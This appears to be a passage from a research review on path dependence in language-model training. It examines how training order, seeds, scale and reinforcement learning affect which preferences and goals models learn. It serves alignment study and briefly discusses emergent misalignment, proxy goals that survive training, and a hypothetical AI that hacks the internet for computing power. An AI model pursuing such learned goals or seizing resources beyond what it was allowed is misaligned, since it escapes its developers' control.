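where n₁ and n₂ count the answers that match each group. A model amplifies an imbalance if its agreement score is further from 50 percent than its training data. If 70 percent of the training answers are Democratic and the model sides with Democrats on 85 percent of the questions, the amplification is 15 points.

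Liu and colleagues compared five sequences of training stages. Besides supervised fine-tuning and DPO, they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward. For each sequence, the table shows the average of the nine figures they report, one for each combination of three models and three pairs of groups, on questions that the training data covered.

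| Sequence of stages | Stage that used the unbalanced answers | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | Supervised fine-tuning | 15.4 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning, DPO | DPO | 16.5 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO | GRPO | 8.9 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | GRPO | 4.4 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | DPO | 12.9 points |

Liu and colleagues infer from the two three-stage sequences that the order of DPO and GRPO matters. But only the last stage used unbalanced answers, so swapping the two methods also changed which one was applied to those answers. Even without a third stage, DPO amplified the imbalance by an average of 7.7 points more than GRPO. The choice of method for the unbalanced data could therefore explain nearly all of the 8.5-point gap between the three-stage sequences.

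Holding the last stage fixed removes this problem, although one sequence then has an extra stage. Adding balanced DPO before GRPO halved the average amplification, from 8.9 to 4.4 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because DPO makes a model confident, so the answers it samples tend to be identical, and GRPO can learn only from differences in reward between them. Amplification fell in all six comparisons with the Llama and OLMo models but rose in all three with Qwen.

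Liu and colleagues repeated all five sequences with two more seeds and still found amplification. This supports the general finding, but showing that order has an effect would require results to differ more between two sequences than between seeds.

Another part of their work includes true swaps of training order. They trained 297 Llama checkpoints on the Democratic and Republican answers, varying the mixture at each stage, and classed each final model as leaning Republican (agreement with Democrats below 0.4), neutral, or leaning Democratic (above 0.6). In 27 pairs, both models used the same mixture for each of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, and only the order of DPO and GRPO differed. Both models ended in the same class in 23 of these pairs. In two pairs, one model leaned Republican and the other Democratic, and in the remaining two, one model was neutral and the other leaned to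 one side.

One of the reversals has a plausible explanation. Both models began with supervised fine-tuning on purely Republican answers. The model ended up leaning Democratic when balanced DPO came before GRPO on purely Democratic answers, but stayed Republican when GRPO came first. GRPO alone left the fine-tuned model Republican regardless of the mixture of answers used, presumably because the model almost never sampled a Democratic answer that training could reward. Balanced DPO may have made such answers common enough for GRPO to reinforce. This resembles Hebbar and Hubinger's sketch in which learning one feature makes another easier to learn.

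Chance might also explain the four exceptions among the 27 pairs. Each pair compares two single runs of one model, and some neighbouring results look erratic. For example, after supervised fine-tuning on Democratic answers and DPO on Republican ones, a final GRPO stage with 90 percent Democratic answers produced a model that leaned Democratic, but raising the share to 100 percent produced one that leaned Republican. Without repeat runs using different seeds, the four exceptions are weak evidence that order matters. The 23 agreements suggest that order usually made little difference to which side the model took, though sorting models into three broad classes would hide smaller shifts.

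### How well an earlier preference survives

Liu and colleagues also asked whether a final stage of training could remove a preference the model already had. This test fits Puffert's idea of path dependence, in which models with different histories still differ after identical later training, though it doesn't swap the order of training. They used supervised fine-tuning to create eleven versions of Llama, with agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99, and then trained each on a range of final mixtures.

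A second round of supervised fine-tuning removed almost all the effect of the earlier training. All eleven models agreed equally with the two groups when each group's answers made up between 40 and 60 percent of the final mixture. DPO preserved much more of the earlier training's effect. After DPO on a balanced mixture, the models stayed close to their original preferences, and those with extreme preferences needed a clear majority of opposing answers to agree equally with both groups.

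The DPO objective itself predicts this. It compares the model's probability for each answer, π(y), with the probability that a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint gives it, π_ref(y). For a question with answers y₁ and y₂, let

x = β [log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))]

where β is a setting that controls how strongly the frozen copy constrains the model. If half the training examples prefer y₁ and half prefer y₂, the average loss is

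−½ log σ(x) − ½ log σ(−x)

where σ is the logistic function. This is lowest at x = 0, which means that the odds between the two answers are the same as they were at the start. Balanced DPO data therefore creates no pressure against an existing preference. Supervised fine-tuning on balanced data has its lowest loss when the two answers are equally likely, whatever the model preferred before.

If a share p of the examples prefers y₁, the optimum under DPO is

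final log-odds = starting log-odds + (1/β) log(p / (1 − p))

so a stronger starting preference takes a more lopsided mixture to cancel. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern. Their comparison doesn't separate the objectives completely, because the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was 40 times that for DPO. Larger steps would also help to erase what came before.

GRPO did not pull the model back toward a frozen copy, but it also sometimes failed to remove a preference. Combining it with DPO often made removal harder. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models could not reach equal agreement under any final mixture. When DPO came last, 3 Llama models, 7 Qwen models and no OLMo models failed in this way. The better order for removing a preference therefore differed between model families.

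In the OLMo refusal experiment, later text washed out the effect of earlier text, whereas here DPO left an earlier preference largely in place. How long an early influence lasts evidently depends on the training that follows it. For Hubinger's argument, this means a proxy can last if it survives the training methods developers actually use after it forms, even if other methods would remove it.

Training history also affected how easily Liu and colleagues could overturn a preference. They compared Llama models that all leaned Democratic after two stages but differed in their first-stage leanings. In one test, they prompted the model to disregard earlier instructions and give the Republican answer. In another, they halved the change that the last stage had made to the weights. The table gives the share of Democratic answers that became Republican.

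| Leaning after the first stage | Prompt demanding the Republican answer | Last stage's change halved |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 2% | 59% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |

The last column is easy to understand, since halving the last stage partly returns a model to its earlier preference. The effect of the prompt is more surprising, because models that had crossed over from the Republican side resisted it best, while those that had started out neutral gave way most often. The models in each row can differ in how strongly they leaned Democratic at the end, so some of this may reflect the strength of the final preference and not its history. Still, like the OLMo branches before DPO, they were classified the same way on the ordinary test but responded differently to what came next.

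A preference for one group's survey answers is closer to a value than a refusal phrase is, but it isn't a learned goal either. Liu and colleagues inferred the preference from the option number the model gave the highest probability, and the test didn't require the model to pursue anything. The amplification also largely disappeared when the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering.

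### Turning a setting up and then down

Developers can change the path by changing a setting partway through training, without changing the data. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) did this with β, a setting in DPO, to test for hysteresis, in which a system's present state depends on past conditions as well as current ones. He regards a higher β as stronger alignment pressure, although in the usual account of DPO a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting checkpoint.

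Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, along two paths with five seeds each. The direct path used β = 0.01 for 200 steps. The detour used β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then β = 0.01 for another 200. He scored each model by how much more probable its correct answers were than its incorrect ones, so a positive score means the correct answers were more probable.

| Test | Direct path | Detour | Difference | Standard deviation of the difference across seeds |
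|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | −0.41 | 0.28 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | −0.26 | 0.16 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | −0.96 | 1.04 |

(The last column is calculated from the effect sizes Pollanen reports.) The differences in logic and format are about one and a half times the seed spread, and both are significant at the 5 percent level in a paired t-test. The difference in resisting false claims is smaller than the spread and isn't significant. For logic, the p-value in a rank-based test is 0.0625, the lowest possible with five pairs. All five seeds moved in the same direction, but five are too few to establish much more than that.

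The detour was also twice as long, so its models might have done worse because they trained for 400 steps instead of 200. A fair comparison would need a direct path of 400 steps at β = 0.01. Pollanen describes the loss as irreversible, but he allowed only 200 steps for recovery. In the one-weight example, a gap also persists for a while after the two copies begin to train on the same data, even though nothing there is irreversible.

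His other results show how easily a single run could mislead. An earlier run with β = 0.01 for 200 steps scored +1.25 on resisting false claims, while the five seeds on the direct path averaged −0.75. The gap of 2.0 is about twice the apparent effect of the detour. The tests were also short, with three questions on logic and two on false claims. At most they measured abilities and habits of answering. The test closest to alignment gave the least certain result.

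### Curricula and schedules that changed little

Some deliberate changes of order had surprisingly little effect. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* compared Pythia models trained under several curricula, which sorted text by linguistic measures, with others trained on a random shuffle. All the models went through the same sequence of phases, and the curricula mainly changed which text a model read in each phase. The sequence stayed the same even though the rearrangement was fairly drastic, since sorting the text also changed when the models read each source.

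If learned goals depend on the overall course of training, this is evidence against strong path dependence. But the phases describe how optimization progresses, and models can go through the same phases and still learn different things from ambiguous data. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues' BERT models matched on ordinary examples but not on HANS. A curriculum could leave the phases unchanged and still determine which of two shortcuts a model adopts. Detecting this would require a test that separates the shortcuts.

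Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring alignment, and found that their learning-rate schedules made no meaningful difference to emergent misalignment. They compared models that had learned the risky financial advice equally well, because a schedule that merely slowed learning would also have reduced misalignment, which could have been mistaken for an effect of the path. Any real effect of the schedules was probably small, since the gaps between runs looked like sampling noise.

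Pollanen's detour and these schedules both changed a setting during training, but they gave different results. The measures and methods differ too much for either result to refute the other. The financial-advice experiment had the better control, because it compared models that had learned the training task equally well. Pollanen's two paths differed in length, and he did not match the resulting models on how much they had learned.

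Small changes to the data, such as those in *An Emergent Mirage*, seem to affect emergent misalignment more than changes to the training schedule do. But because these data changes alter the content of the examples, they can't show whether training on the same examples in a different order would have produced a different model.

There was also little to reorder in the financial-advice runs, because every example was of one kind. A schedule could make some examples count for more than others, but it couldn't move a competing influence earlier or later. In the OLMo experiment, two kinds of text pushed refusal in different directions, and whichever came last had the greater effect. A CoinRun curriculum that separated the levels with randomly placed coins from the rest would create a similar competition between influences. It might change the agents' goal even if changing the learning rate never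 did.

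## Does variation between runs shrink with scale and longer pretraining?

Most of the seed comparisons so far used small networks or models as old as BERT. If the spread between runs shrinks as models grow and train on more text, the disagreements among maze agents and BERT fine-tunings might occur only in small or lightly trained models. On average, runs of larger models make more similar next-word predictions. The evidence is much more mixed for abilities and for choices that the training data leave open.

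### Fifty pretraining runs

Repeating a language model's pretraining is expensive, so few groups have done it often enough to measure the variation between runs. For PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues retrained Pythia, a family of open language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the originals, there are ten runs per size and fifty in all. Each run covered 300 billion tokens of English text in 143,000 steps.

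Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent between seeds of the same size, and the models' internal representations of grammar and meaning developed on much the same schedule. The models agreed less about individual answers. The experimenters measured this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and pₑ is the share expected by chance. They compared each model with the one trained from seed 0. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models were probably all making the same wrong default choices. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On questions with four equally popular options, that would mean giving the same answer 62.5 percent of the time.

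Meanwhile, each run's answers kept moving closer to its own final answers, which still differed between runs. In Hebbar and Hubinger's terms, consistency over time rose through the last nine-tenths of training while consistency between runs stayed flat.

Two runs, both at 410 million parameters, were outliers. Their training loss spiked, and their accuracy dropped suddenly and ended more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. Van der Wal and colleagues used summary statistics of the weights to sort every checkpoint into one of five states. Normal runs went through the states in order, but the two outliers entered one of the states too early, skipped the next and later fell back to an earlier one. These irregularities began long before test scores fell, but the researchers still needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

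Both outliers had 410 million parameters, but this is only weak evidence that larger models are less stable, because two outliers placed at random among the fifty runs would share a size about 18 percent of the time. The timing of changes of state also varied more among the other eight runs at 410 million parameters than among those at 160 million, which is some further evidence. At the least, size did not make every aspect of training more uniform.

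Each new seed in the main set changed both the initial weights and the order of the data, so the results measure their combined effect. Van der Wal and colleagues also released six runs at 160 million parameters that separate the two, but their analysis doesn't use them. Of these runs, three vary only the data order and three only the initial weights. The analysis also settles little about the models' behavior. Scores for gender bias varied widely between seeds, but the researchers attribute this to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias.

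### How alike are the models' predictions?

A multiple-choice answer records only a model's top choice. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full predictions of PolyPythias models. In any context, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token w. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one model's probabilities p lie from another's, p′:

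KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / p′(w)]

It is zero when the predictions are identical. Averaging over contexts and over pairs of seeds gives the expected divergence per token,

D = E[KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ′)]

where θ and θ′ are the weights of two models trained from different seeds. (The original measure, which they call convergence, is −D, so higher values mean more similar models.) They estimated it from five of the ten seeds at each size, on 4,662 tokens of held-out text.

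Training went through four phases:

| Steps | Difference between seeds | What the models were learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Barely changes | Almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | How to use the context |
| 2,000 onward | Falls slowly, at least in larger models | How to continue patterns from earlier in the text, among other things |

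Prediction improved throughout training, including the third phase, when the models were becoming less alike. Models can therefore all get closer to the true distribution of text while diverging from one another, so a steadily falling loss does not show that different seeds are converging on one solution.

In the last phase, runs of larger models became similar again faster, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they began. They began fairly close together because untrained models all give nearly uniform predictions. The 410-million-parameter sample included one of the two outlier runs, which would tend to make the benefit of size look smaller.

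The smallest models converged least, even though they had the most training for their size. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, about 21,000 per parameter for the smallest and 730 for the largest, so more training per parameter can't explain the pattern. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions.

Convergence was also uneven across words. Models from different seeds agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words, such as determiners and prepositions. They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On infrequent tokens, models differed more after training than before it. Among examples the paper lists, the divergence ranged from 0.013 to 2.87, a factor of more than 200.

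### Kirk's argument about longer pretraining

Developers usually care about a model after fine-tuning. The main argument about variation at that stage is Kirk's claim in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* that the more thoroughly a model is pretrained, the more alike its fine-tuned versions will be.

Kirk starts by contrasting two models. Juneja and colleagues found that fine-tunings of BERT on the same task often lack linear mode connectivity, and that those that lack it tend to generalize in different ways. They did not see the same separation in fine-tunings of RoBERTa, which has a similar design but was pretrained for much longer on more data. Kirk adds that averaging the weights of several RoBERTa fine-tunings can give a good model, which would be unlikely if loss barriers separated them. He also cites an experiment in which fine-tunings from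 later checkpoints of a single RoBERTa pretraining run were better connected. This is closer to a controlled test, since only the amount of pretraining changes, but it used only one pair of models for each condition.

Kirk also gives an opposite example, an OpenAI project on summarizing text in which results varied between seeds. Its researchers trained reward models, which score answers for use in reinforcement learning, from 3 to 10 seeds and kept the best. This improved performance, so the models must have differed in quality. Kirk guesses that the underlying language model was far from fully trained.

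He reasons that a pretrained model has many features that could help with a new task, and that different combinations of them may fit the fine-tuning data equally well but generalize differently. After longer pretraining, he expects one set of features to be clearly the most useful, so every fine-tuning run will adopt it. He also expects the model to start fine-tuning deeper in a valley of the pretraining loss. If the new task is compatible with pretraining, its loss should have a similar valley, and the fine-tuned models should all stay in it unless the learning rate is large enough to move them out.

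The largest language models of the time had gone through their data only once, so Kirk considered them unconverged, like BERT. He predicted that fine-tuning them would be path-dependent in his sense. He thought smaller models trained for longer, such as Chinchilla and LLaMA, might fine-tune more consistently than larger ones with the same expected pretraining loss, such as GPT-3 and PaLM. He wrote the post in about two hours and called its conclusions speculative.

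Even if he is right, consistent fine-tuning would not necessarily be good. Kirk notes that the shared outcome could be bad, and that developers would then find it harder to change.

### Later evidence on fine-tuning

The most direct follow-up is Thaman's Stanford course project, *Effects of Pre-training and Fine-tuning Time on the Linear Connectivity*. Thaman fine-tuned BERT and two sizes of RoBERTa on judging paraphrases and sentence pairs, using two seeds for each model. The largest barriers between seeds were smaller for RoBERTa than for BERT, and smallest for the larger RoBERTa. Barriers also shrank as fine-tuning went on.

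Thaman reads this as support for the claim that more pretraining makes fine-tuning runs more similar. But the larger RoBERTa has nearly three times as many parameters as the smaller one, so size could account for the difference. BERT and RoBERTa also differ in batch size, learning rate and data. With one pair of seeds per model, the results fit Kirk's argument but add little to his evidence.

In Lu and colleagues' OLMo experiment, the advantage of the safety text over web text varied more across seeds after longer pretraining, though Kirk's argument suggests it should vary less. Its standard deviation was roughly one percentage point after 49 billion tokens and 4.5 points after 504 billion. This casts some doubt on Kirk's argument but doesn't refute it, because three seeds give a poor estimate of a spread and the post-training included preference optimization as well as supervised fine-tuning.

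*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that extending pretraining can make a model perform worse after instruction tuning, which trains it to follow requests. The paper attributes this to "progressive sensitivity", in which longer pretraining leaves the weights more fragile to later updates. This also complicates the picture of a model resting securely in a deep valley. If small updates can change behaviour more, random differences between fine-tuning runs might matter more too. But the damage could also be the same in every run, making them all worse without making them less alike. Telling which happens would require comparing several fine-tuning seeds at each length of pretraining.

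PolyPythias also shows that a single pass through the data is weak evidence that a model is undertrained. A common rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation would give the 410-million-parameter model about 8.2 billion tokens. It trained on 37 times as many, and its scores kept improving past that point. But agreement between seeds on individual answers did not increase after step 10,000, so very long pretraining need not make separate pretraining runs more alike. This doesn't contradict Kirk, whose claim is about fine-tunings of one pretrained model.

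### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

Variation can also grow with scale before it shrinks. Suppose a model of a given size has probability p of learning some ability. The variance between seeds, p(1 − p), is highest when half the runs succeed and close to zero when almost all fail or almost all succeed. If larger models are more likely to learn the ability, the variance will be greatest at intermediate sizes.

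*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* describes a task in which PolyPythias models must repeat a number from earlier in a sequence. At the smaller sizes, models trained from some seeds never learned to do this. At 160 and 410 million parameters, the models from all ten seeds learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

To see what the late learners lacked, the experimenters also inserted the attention patterns of a model that had just acquired an ability into its previous checkpoint, leaving the rest unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed except the attention patterns that pick out the relevant parts of the text. Larger models seem to develop these patterns sooner and more reliably, which would explain why, as models grow, seeds come to differ in when they learn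 an ability rather than whether they learn it.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found a similar change in models from the Qwen2.5 family. Pretraining many large models would have cost too much, so the experimenters randomized the final attention layer and the output layer of a finished model, then continued its training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each condition. With 10 percent questions, the 0.5-billion-parameter models formed two clusters. Models in one cluster failed to produce answers in the required format and scored near zero, while those in the other did at least as well as guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around the guessing level or above it. The smaller models also stopped splitting into two clusters when questions made up more than 20 percent of the data.

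In the results above, scale eventually removes the variation. It doesn't in another experiment from the same paper, which is closer to the problem of learned goals. The models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fitted all the question examples. One uses the structure of the sentence to find the main auxiliary verb, and the other relies on the linear order of the words. On the test sentences, a model following the first rule would score 100 percent and a model following the second would score zero.

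With 80 seeds at each size, three-layer models clustered around 70 percent, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored zero. The larger models were more systematic, and they differed more sharply in which rule they followed. Changing the training data made the structural rule more or less common, but no mixture tested produced it in every seed.

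More capacity helps a model learn an ability because training penalizes failing to learn it. It doesn't help in the same way when two answers fit the data equally well. By analogy, a larger CoinRun agent might pursue its goal more competently without becoming any more likely to prefer the coin. These six-layer models are tiny and trained on artificial English, so they can't show how far the analogy holds, but they do show that greater competence doesn't necessarily bring greater agreement between seeds.

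Agreement or disagreement between runs at a single model size can therefore be misleading. Ten small models may agree because none has the ability being tested, and ten medium-sized ones may disagree about something that every larger model will learn. Neither result shows whether larger models will vary in which of two goals they learn.

### An extra stage whose benefit depends on the seed

With small models, whether a training method appears to help can even vary from run to run. In pre-pretraining, developers briefly train a model on an artificial language, such as long strings of matching brackets, before training it on ordinary text. An earlier result suggested that a model trained this way could need 33 percent less text to reach a given performance, but that result came from one run of a billion-parameter model.

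Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tested the method on six European languages. At the smallest model size, they combined each language with four artificial languages and two ways of splitting text into tokens, and ran each of the 48 setups with three seeds. The method helped with all three seeds in 20 setups and hurt with all three in 6. In the other 22, it helped with some seeds and hurt with others.

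If the sign of each result were a coin flip, we would expect about 6 setups with consistent gains, 6 with consistent losses and 36 with mixed results. Far more setups than that had consistent gains, so the method probably helps on average. But an experimenter with one run per setup could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion for a particular language.

Results were also unstable in larger models of up to 884 million parameters. But all the models trained on only about 655 million tokens, fewer than three per parameter, so the largest had the least training for their size. Riazhskykh and colleagues acknowledge that their models are undertrained, though they thought further training was unlikely to reverse the results because the loss curves looked steady.

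*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, in most cases with 21 to 100 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining. In the main comparison, which covered models up to 3 billion parameters, a stage of bracket matching raised the average benchmark score by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and data. A control stage of ordinary text had little effect. The two 3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens scored 1.6 and 1.2 points higher than their counterparts.

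This supports the average benefit but provides little evidence about whether seeds agree more at that scale. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained one run for nearly every configuration and used three seeds for only one comparison, at 3 billion parameters. They call a gain stable if it is larger than its standard deviation across checkpoints of the same run, which tests consistency over time, not between runs. They do suggest that small experiments might be noisier because they use smaller batches, which make each training step more random. Earlier studies typically used batches of 32 sequences, compared with 512 in theirs.

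The bracket stage came first and lasted 500 steps, about 1 percent of the longest run. If the gain from it persists while noise between seeds declines, larger models could resemble one another more closely and still depend on how their training began.

### Fine-tunings that share a base model

Kirk's evidence comes mostly from fine-tuning runs that started from the same pretrained model, so the pretraining seed doesn't vary between them. As with curricula, the spread between finished models comes partly from each stage of training. Repeating the fine-tuning from one base model measures only the variation between fine-tuning runs, not how their average result would change if developers repeated the pretraining.

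These experiments use a single BERT base model and a single RoBERTa base model. Kirk proposes that long pretraining makes one set of features stand out. That set might be the same in every long pretraining run, or it might differ between runs even if all fine-tunings of each base model agreed perfectly. If half of all base models led to goal A and half to goal B, two fine-tunings of one base model would always have the same goal, while two models trained separately from the start would have the same goal only half the time.

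Longer pretraining might then change the main source of variation from the fine-tuning seed to the pretraining seed without removing the variation. The 278 pretraining runs in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* suggest that the pretraining seed can affect how fine-tuned models generalize enough for this to happen.

The 80 models in the Qwen experiment shared everything except the randomized layers, so they probably differed less than 80 separately pretrained models would have. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* still found two clusters at the smaller size, so the disagreement at that size is more convincing than the agreement at the larger size. PolyPythias, by contrast, varies pretraining fully, but its analysis stops before any fine-tuning.

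### Agreement on average, disagreement where it counts

Models can look almost interchangeable when compared on next-word prediction. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 models, with six seeds for each of three architectures. From step 80 of 4,000 onward, any two models' log-probabilities for words in a large test set had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when their architectures differed.

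Much of this agreement comes from things that any language model has to learn. Across a wider collection of models, Michaelov and colleagues explained up to 98 percent of the variance in these predictions using three properties of a word: how common it is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how close its meaning is to the context. Correlations were already so high by step 80 that models seem to need little learning to achieve them. In an extreme case that Fehlauer and colleagues give, two models that predict words only from their frequency can be almost perfectly correlated even if one is much more confident than the other.

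KL divergence avoids that problem, but a rare disagreement can still have little effect on its average. Suppose two models make identical predictions except in one context out of every 10,000. In that context, the first model gives option A a probability of 90 percent and option B 10 percent, and the second does the reverse. The divergence there is 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76, but the average over all contexts is only 0.00018. A random sample of 4,662 tokens, the number in the PolyPythias comparison, would have a 63 percent chance of including no such context. If A were the action that served one candidate goal and B the action that served another, the models would have different goals but nearly indistinguishable average predictions.

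The Qwen models show a milder version of this with real data. Training loss across the 80 seeds formed a single smooth hump, but loss on multiple-choice questions fell into clusters, because some models had learned to answer in the right format and others hadn't.

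## Would learned objectives be stable in frontier systems?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek call it infeasible to repeat their maze experiments on frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. Anyone who expects separate runs of such a model to learn the same objective therefore has to extrapolate from smaller ones. The optimistic version of the extrapolation has four premises:

1. The spread between runs falls as models grow.
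2. The trend continues up to frontier size.
3. Models that make similar predictions have similar objectives.
4. Reinforcement learning doesn't drive the runs apart again.

The argument depends on all four premises. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 percent.

### Does the spread keep falling?

The first premise has some support beyond the finding that larger PolyPythias models make more similar predictions. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on programming problems, with three seeds for each of three recipes at two model sizes. Test scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion parameters and 0.5 points or less for those with 32 billion. The paper cites this as evidence that smaller models are more sensitive to initialization.

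But some measures hardly vary even in tiny models. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports five training runs of a 111-million-parameter model at each of many settings, and the loss on held-out text was almost the same across the five. The exception was a high, constant learning rate, under which the loss sometimes spiked and some runs failed to recover. If loss varies this little between small models that differ in so much else, then similar loss across runs of a large model is weak evidence about its goals.

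Accuracy on particular tasks can vary far more. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared fine-tuned language models over five seeds. Accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points (a variance of 18.22). In the experiment on turning statements into questions, larger models split more sharply between two rules than smaller ones did.

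The best evidence for the second premise is that developers can forecast some properties of large training runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted curves to how performance rises as reinforcement learning continues. Llama-4 Scout, which divides its work among 16 expert subnetworks, followed the same kind of predictable curve as an 8-billion-parameter model.

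These curves forecast a score, but a goal may have no visible effect until a model is capable enough to act on it. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger imagine AI systems that learn to automate a factory and eventually become able to hack the internet for more computing power. Small models can't hack the internet, so they would all behave alike in this respect even if their goals differed. A trend among small models doesn't show how goals learned on simple tasks will carry over once new actions become possible.

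### Do similar predictions mean similar objectives?

If two language models assigned the same probabilities to every next token in every possible context, no behavioural test could find a difference in their goals. The third premise is correct to this extent. But real models' probabilities are only close on average, so the models can still choose differently in rare contexts.

In long tasks, small differences also add up. Suppose one model writes a text of n tokens. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence between the two models over the whole text is

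KL(whole text) = Σ E[KLₜ], summed over t = 1 to n

where KLₜ is the divergence at token t and the expectation is over texts that the first model might write. With an average divergence of only 0.001 per token, a text of 10,000 tokens has a total divergence of 10. Such a text would typically be about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as probable under the first model as under the second.

Different outputs don't necessarily mean that the models have different goals, since two models, like two programmers, can write quite different code for the same purpose. But the calculation does show that near-identical predictions for single words don't guarantee near-identical conduct over a long task.

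Small differences can accumulate during an interaction even when a model's weights stay the same. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports tests of five models on a benchmark of calling software tools, each under ten random seeds. Scores on single exchanges were fairly stable. Over several turns, they deviated by up to about 3 percent, because an early difference could change later tool calls and the course of the whole interaction. Separately trained models would show this variation as well as any difference that training had produced.

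### How reinforcement learning can magnify chance

A language model in reinforcement learning trains on answers it writes itself. If one run happens to succeed early with an approach that another run hasn't tried, reward makes that approach more common in the first run, and the two runs soon train on different answers.

A simple model shows when this feedback matters. Suppose a language model can attempt a task by approach A or approach B and starts by using both equally. Let x be the amount by which the share of A exceeds one half, and let d be A's success rate minus B's. Reward shifts the model toward whichever approach works better, and practice improves whichever approach it uses more. While x and d are small, one can write

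change in x per step = kd − hx

change in d per step = cx − gd

Here k is how strongly reward shifts the choice, and c is how quickly extra practice opens a gap in skill. The other two terms counteract this feedback. h is the strength of the pull back toward the starting model, for example from a penalty on drifting away from it, and g is how quickly the gap in skill closes, perhaps because practice with one approach also helps the other.

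With small steps, an initial lean grows if kc > gh and dies out if kc < gh. If k = c = 0.1, h = g = 0.05, and x and d both start at 0.1 percentage points, each step enlarges both by 5 percent, and they reach about 13 points after 100 steps. A seed that starts with the opposite lean ends up equally far on the other side. If h and g are 0.15 instead, the lean shrinks by 5 percent a step and the two seeds converge.

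Developers choose some of these quantities, such as the penalty on drift. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post similarly said that path dependence probably varies between training processes and that developers should treat it as something they can change.

Under the same equations, seeds can agree closely even when feedback is strong. If the pretrained model already favours A by a wide margin, random variation between runs will seldom reverse that preference, and feedback will strengthen it in nearly every run. Seeds disagree mainly when the starting point is close to balance. If an earlier training stage had been different, every run might have started out favouring B and ended with B.

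This model applies only to approaches that practice can improve. When two goals always earn the same reward, as "get the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun's training levels, this feedback can't begin. Random updates could still shift the balance between the goals, and the reward would not reverse the shift.

### How large is the spread in practice?

Recent measurements of reinforcement learning in language models are more reassuring than the wide spreads that Nagarajan and colleagues found in Breakout. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* used three independent runs to estimate an error margin of ±0.02 on the fitted performance ceiling.

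*PRIOR* (2026) concerns a 7-billion-parameter model that uses tools to answer questions about images. The experimenters fine-tuned it on two sets of examples to make two versions, then gave both the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers. Each of the 32 updates used 512 questions, with five answers per question. They ran the reinforcement learning with three seeds per version.

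| Source | Model | Spread over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion parameters, code | About 0.7 to 1.0 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion parameters, code | 0.5 points or less |
| *PRIOR* | 7 billion parameters, first fine-tuning set | 0.19 points (mean 69.58%) |
| *PRIOR* | 7 billion parameters, second fine-tuning set | 1.08 points (mean 67.47%) |

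(The spreads are standard deviations.) This is the best support for the fourth premise. Chance differences evidently don't have to grow into large differences in performance, at least when all runs start from the same pretrained model and last no longer than these did.

Still, the spread in *PRIOR* was more than five times as large after one kind of fine-tuning as after the other, although the reinforcement learning was the same. With three seeds for each kind of fine-tuning, this could be luck. If the true spreads were equal and the scores normally distributed, a ratio at least this far from one would occur about 6 percent of the time. If the difference is real, seed variance depends on the training recipe, and a laboratory can't measure it for one recipe and assume it will be the same for another. The overall score also hides variation on individual benchmarks. On one of the five, the noisier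 version had a standard deviation of 3.36 points.

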